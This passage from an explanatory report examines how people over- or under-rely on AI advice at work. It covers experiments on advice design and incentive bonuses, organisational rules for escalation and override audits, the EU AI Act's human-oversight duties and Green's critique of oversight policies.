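People also need time and knowledge to act on attention signals. The chess researchers give the example of a pilot who needs an instruction to avoid a collision and has no time to think about alternatives. A non-specialist manager who learns only that a date looks doubtful can't do much about it herself, so the warning helps only if she passes it to someone who can.

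### How the measures compare

Each of these experiments changed what one person saw before making a decision. None tested a manager choosing between a specialist's answer and a chatbot's. They also measured different outcomes, so the table compares kinds of error rather than effect sizes.

| Measure | Error it may reduce | Error it risks | Strength of evidence, and who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
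| Recording one's own answer first, or waiting for the advice | Overreliance | Underreliance | Mixed: less overreliance among online volunteers (Buçinca and colleagues), but no systematic effect of an early estimate among loan specialists (Dreyfuss and Hoong) |
| Explanations that make advice easier to check | Overreliance | Little benefit for people who lack the knowledge to check | Limited: online volunteers solving mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) |
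| Written reasons for a recommendation | None clearly shown | Overreliance, especially on advice to reject | Moderate: one field experiment with 72 experts and 156 non-experts (Lane and colleagues) |
| Fewer categories | Underreliance | Overreliance where specialists know something the AI doesn't | Moderate: one randomised experiment with 149 loan specialists, who added no information of their own (Dreyfuss and Hoong) |
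| Abstention | Underreliance among self-described experts, and in theory overreliance on uncertain advice | Underreliance among less confident people, and too much trust in the remaining advice | Limited: one online experiment, in which all the advice was appropriate (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*) |
| Attention signals | Worse decisions after the advice stops | Missing the right action, especially among novices | Limited: one experiment with about 300 chess players, from amateurs to masters (Poulidis and colleagues) |

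## Organisational rules that preserve expert judgement

Hiding or simplifying an AI's answer doesn't help the engineer if nobody has to ask him anything. In the delivery-date example, the manager can get a plan from a chatbot, promise the customer five months and tell him afterwards. An organisation can make this harder with decision rights, its rules on who may decide, whom they must consult and who may stop a decision. It can also change how it handles disagreement, checks its staff and pays them. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures:

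| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist records a view before anyone circulates the AI's | Specialists adjust their estimates to the AI's without anyone noticing | Partly tested: recording a first answer had mixed effects on individuals |
| A written form for objections that come from AI | Specialists spend hours answering claims that nobody can check | Proposed |
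| Protected escalation | Specialists fear punishment for disagreeing | Proposed |
| Judging overrides by what the specialist knew at the time | Managers punish sound overrides that turn out badly | Proposed |
| Test cases with known errors | Staff approve output without checking it | Common in experiments, untested as a workplace routine |
| Regular work without AI | Specialists get out of practice | Proposed |
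| Bonuses for independent judgement | Thinking costs more effort than it earns | Tested in one experiment with 180 non-specialists |

### Asking the specialist first

Under the first rule in the table, the engineer would enter twelve months, with certification as the main reason, before he or the manager could share a chatbot's plan. The file would then show any later change, and the manager would know his original figure was independent of the chatbot's, unless he had consulted one on his phone first. She could still give the chatbot more weight.

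Some radiologists already interpret an image before they see the AI's advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, give the example of ClearRead Xray, which hundreds of institutions use. They warn that experts can spend a lot of time reconciling their judgement with advice that contradicts it. American hospitals have mostly declined to have a second radiologist read each image because of the cost, although a second reading improves accuracy. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore propose AI that advises only when the likely improvement is worth the expert's time. This added more value than conventional AI advice in simulations using real data, but they modelled how experts respond and did not observe them at work.

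A firm can save specialists' time by asking for their view only on decisions that are hard to reverse. The consultancy Deloitte cites Amazon's distinction between "one-way door" decisions, which call for a methodical approach, and "two-way door" decisions, which people can make quickly. A delivery date in a signed contract is a one-way door, while a draft schedule that the manager can change next week is a two-way door.

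### A form for objections that come from AI

The manager spent about a minute getting eight objections from a chatbot, and the engineer would need more than five hours to answer them. A short form would return some of that work to her. For one objection, she might write:

| Field | Her entry |
|---|---|
| What she asked | Whether the engineer is being too cautious |
| Facts she supplied | His explanation, but not the safety standard or the laboratory's rejection letters |
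| Source | A numbered clause of the safety standard |
| Claim that someone can check | The laboratory accepts partial submissions |

The engineer can see at once that she asked a leading question and left out the rejection letters. If only two of the eight objections contain a checkable claim, and he answers only those, his work falls from 320 minutes to 80.

The form could also exclude a good objection that the manager can't yet support. She might correctly suspect that the laboratory's queue is shorter now but have no source. She should still be able to question the engineer, for instance by asking when he last checked the queue. He should have to support his estimate too, for example by stating how long certification took last time. If only the manager had to provide evidence, the form would give his estimate the same unfair advantage that the planning tool's date had when every change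 needed a director's signature.

### Protected escalation

Escalation means taking a disagreement to someone with the authority to settle it. It is protected if the organisation doesn't punish people who escalate in good faith, even when they turn out to be wrong. By her account, Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted a sepsis alert, could escalate but had no such protection.

A useful rule would name the person who must answer, set a time limit and specify what happens in the meantime. The manager could wait two days before promising a date, but a hospital would need a doctor who can answer within minutes. At the insurer Liberty Mutual, claims adjusters can override AI suggestions. Deloitte quotes a leader there on the main question once AI enters a workflow: "Who gets to disagree with it, and how fast?" Deloitte recommends that organisations build override privileges and escalation paths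 into their systems, but it sells advice on such matters and reports no results from following this recommendation.

A written promise of protection may do little to protect the engineer if his manager also decides on his promotion. The firm could compare the later performance ratings of people who escalated with those of similar colleagues who didn't. Employees may also be able to negotiate stronger protection, because the EU AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

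### When it pays to act on objections

If a firm protects objections, it will probably receive more of them, and some will be wrong. Suppose a manufacturer's specialists raise 50 objections a year to AI recommendations. The firm spends $1,000 reviewing each one and then acts on all of them. Sixty per cent are right. Each of these saves $20,000 compared with following the AI, while each wrong one loses $10,000. The firm's gain is:

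30 × $20,000 − 20 × $10,000 − 50 × $1,000 = $350,000

If a share *p* of the objections is right, the average gain from each is:

$20,000*p* − $10,000(1 − *p*) − $1,000 = $30,000*p* − $11,000

The firm breaks even when about 37 per cent of objections are right. It can therefore benefit from specialists who are wrong more often than they are right, because a right objection saves twice as much as a wrong one loses. If a wrong objection instead cost $100,000, perhaps because it delayed a product launch, at least 84 per cent of objections would have to be right for the firm to break even.

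A firm that acts on every objection in effect gives its specialists an unlimited veto. Suppose they notice this and raise another 100 objections that they are less sure of, and only 25 are right. The 25 correct objections save $500,000, the 75 wrong ones lose $750,000, and reviewing all 100 costs $100,000. The net loss of $350,000 cancels the whole gain from the original 50 objections.

A reviewer who can reject objections limits this damage. Suppose she upholds 90 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones:

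| | Gain from 50 objections | Gain from 150 objections |
|---|---|---|
| The firm acts on every objection | $350,000 | $0 |
| The reviewer rejects some | $390,000 | $365,000 |

An unlimited veto can lead to worse decisions. In the study of bail decisions, most judges did worse than the algorithm they could override.

A firm rarely knows how many objections were right. If it promises the customer twelve months and delivers in eleven, the engineer may have been right, or the team may have taken eleven months only because it had twelve. So the firm should do the calculation with several plausible figures. If objections are worthwhile even when it assumes that only 45 per cent are right, it doesn't need to know whether the true share is 50 or 60.

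### Judging overrides fairly

In the bonus experiment by Kremer and colleagues, managers were especially likely to penalise an override that turned out badly. A fairer rule is to judge the decision by what the specialist knew at the time. Suppose Farid, who maintains motors at a bottling plant, hears an unusual noise and estimates a 60 per cent chance that a motor will fail. The software recommends leaving the motor in place, but he replaces it, and the workshop finds nothing wrong. If a failure costs the plant as much as a needless replacement, he made the right choice, although four in ten such choices will look like mistakes afterwards.

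His supervisor can judge his override fairly only if he recorded the noise and how confident he was before the workshop reported its result. Otherwise, he may remember having better reasons than he did, and she may decide that the motor was obviously sound. The record would also keep the plant from giving him too much credit when a poor override turns out well.

This rule also gives Farid an easy excuse, because he can claim 60 per cent confidence about anything. An audit therefore has to examine many overrides together. If his stated confidence is accurate, about 30 of every 50 overrides he makes at 60 per cent confidence should be correct, with chance variation usually between 23 and 37. If only 15 are correct, he is overconfident.

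The auditor should also examine a random sample of cases in which Farid followed the software. If she looks only at overrides, he can avoid scrutiny by never overriding, and she will miss every bad recommendation he accepted. Deloitte recommends logging all disagreements between people and AI. This would help if the log also included objections that specialists raised and then dropped.

### Test cases and work without AI

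An organisation can test whether people still check AI output by giving them cases whose answers it already knows. For example, it could give a weld inspector 20 images of faulty welds that the software has supposedly passed, mixed with images of sound ones. Without the sound welds, an inspector who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test should use old welds so that no customer receives a faulty part.

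If the inspector catches 15 of the 20 faults, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent. That range is too wide to rank her against a colleague, but combining the results of ten inspectors would show how well the group catches faults. The firm should also choose faults like those the software misses, because engineers who notice an absurd two-week deadline may still not notice that a sensible-looking plan leaves out certification.

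Researchers use planted errors to measure overreliance, as in the experiment with Greek teachers. It isn't known whether regular tests at work keep people alert in general or only when they suspect a test.

Occasional work without AI may also protect specialists' skill, although the colonoscopy evidence does not establish that people lose skill permanently. The increase in mistakes can be small. Ruth, the invented insurance assessor, gets 70 of 100 claims right alone and 79 with AI. If she assesses one claim in 20 without it, she will make about 0.45 more mistakes per 100 claims. The firm can reduce this increase by having the software check those claims after she records her decision.

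The firm also learns how good she is without AI. But no study described here shows how much unaided work a specialist needs to maintain her skill, and one claim in 20 may be too few to prevent any decline.

### Paying people to think for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off*, which first appeared in 2025, and the paper that Holstein and colleagues presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026 are the same study. It starts from the idea that even someone who knows exactly how accurate an AI is may rely on it too much, because thinking takes effort. In the researchers' model, a person accepts the AI's advice when:

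P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI is the AI's chance of being right, P_H is the person's chance, and λ is the penalty for the effort. The person gains γ for a correct decision and loses β for a wrong one.

Suppose an assessor gains £3 for a correct decision, loses £2 for a wrong one and would give up 50p to avoid the effort of working through a claim. Avoiding that effort is then worth 10 percentage points of accuracy to her (£0.50 / £5). If she would be right 85 per cent of the time, she will follow any AI that is right at least 75 per cent of the time. Under the model, a bonus of about 59p for each claim she decides correctly by herself (50p / 0.85) would stop her following an AI less accurate than she is.

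To test the idea, Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. They could accept the answer or go to another screen and choose one themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes:

- **No bonus:** 6p for every correct answer.
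- **Fixed bonus:** 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the picture.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p for solving a picture on which the AI had low confidence.

Everyone could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
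| Chose to solve the picture but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Average number of pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer directly, but many then entered the same answer themselves. This was most common under the fixed bonus, where entering an answer themselves could earn them extra money on every picture. An identical answer doesn't prove copying, because someone working honestly will often agree with a correct AI. But some participants wrote that they chose to solve pictures just to get the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. An employer who paid a fixed bonus for "independent" decisions might see direct acceptance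 fall sharply while many decisions stayed the same.

The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weak. The paper reports a statistically significant gain of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people couldn't distinguish from chance. The researchers gave some participants' results more weight than others', and their tests seem to treat the data as if far more people had taken part. The fall in direct acceptance is large enough to be convincing without this method.

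People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a higher mental load. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 correct pictures per person in five minutes, compared with 16 with no bonus and 17 with the fixed bonus. An employer who cares about volume might prefer either of the other schemes, while a hospital might accept slower work in return for fewer mistakes.

Like abstention, a targeted bonus depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. The engineer would have earned nothing extra for finding the certification missing from the chatbot's plan. The participants were not specialists, and Holstein and colleagues note that careers and professional commitment may motivate employees in ways that small payments can't represent.

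### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants can therefore fall under these rules, but a chatbot that a manager asks for a delivery date normally wouldn't.

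The Act names automation bias directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

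An additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces, requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate checks matter because, in the flight experiment by Skitka's group, two people working together missed as many problems as one person alone.

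Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the AI system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell employees before using it at the workplace. They have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs would give an auditor some material, but they may not record why a specialist disagreed, and some decisions take longer than six months to prove right or wrong.

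The duty to make people aware of automation bias may be hard to enforce, because it is much harder to prove what an overseer was aware of when she accepted a score than to show that the provider included a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the employer decides whether staff lose a bonus for using the override button that a provider installed. The deployer's duty to give overseers authority could help if courts interpret it as requiring that overseers can use that authority without being punished.

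Courts have not had to decide this, because the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before that deadline. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, the duties now apply from these dates:

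| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also weakened a broader duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

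### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, and concluded that most evidence contradicts this assumption. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular recommendation, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score.

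Some of the policies restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee approve everything. Others give officials real discretion, but Green cites evidence that people often use it badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

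The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which people can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green replies that people often override algorithms wrongly, that explanations can increase their trust in bad advice, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

He concludes from this that if officials and the public believe a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes, they will accept a flawed algorithm they might otherwise have rejected. When it causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision, although senior officials chose the system and set the working conditions.

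Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no reason to use it. If the score is supposed to improve sentences, it has to influence them, and the court then needs to know whether judges can tell a good score from a bad one.

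Green proposes "institutional oversight" of government algorithms, under which an agency must justify an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public must be able to review this justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has democratic approval. If a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He does not want to remove people from decisions or ban all government algorithms.

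The evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken risk scores, but he also cites a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. In a later sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose good treatments far more often than they would have by always following it. These results support Green's demand for evidence about each particular use more than they support a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

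The AI Act also doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. This answers part of Green's objection, but an employer could still point to a human reviewer to reassure people about a system that no reviewer can check properly. The duties in Article 26 fall on the organisation, so if regulators enforce them, it is harder to pass all the blame to an employee.

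Institutional oversight can also fail when ministers or the public approve a harmful system based on false or incomplete information, as Australia's cabinet did with Robodebt. People who approve a system in advance also can't know facts about a particular patient, such as the dialysis catheter that Hart, the nurse, noticed.

A company could apply Green's standard before it makes an engineer's signature the safeguard for its planning tool. It could give several engineers the tool's proposed schedules for past projects, including some that omit certification, and count how many of the omissions they catch. If they catch most of them with an hour per schedule but few with five minutes, the company should pay for the hour, use the tool for fewer projects or do without it.
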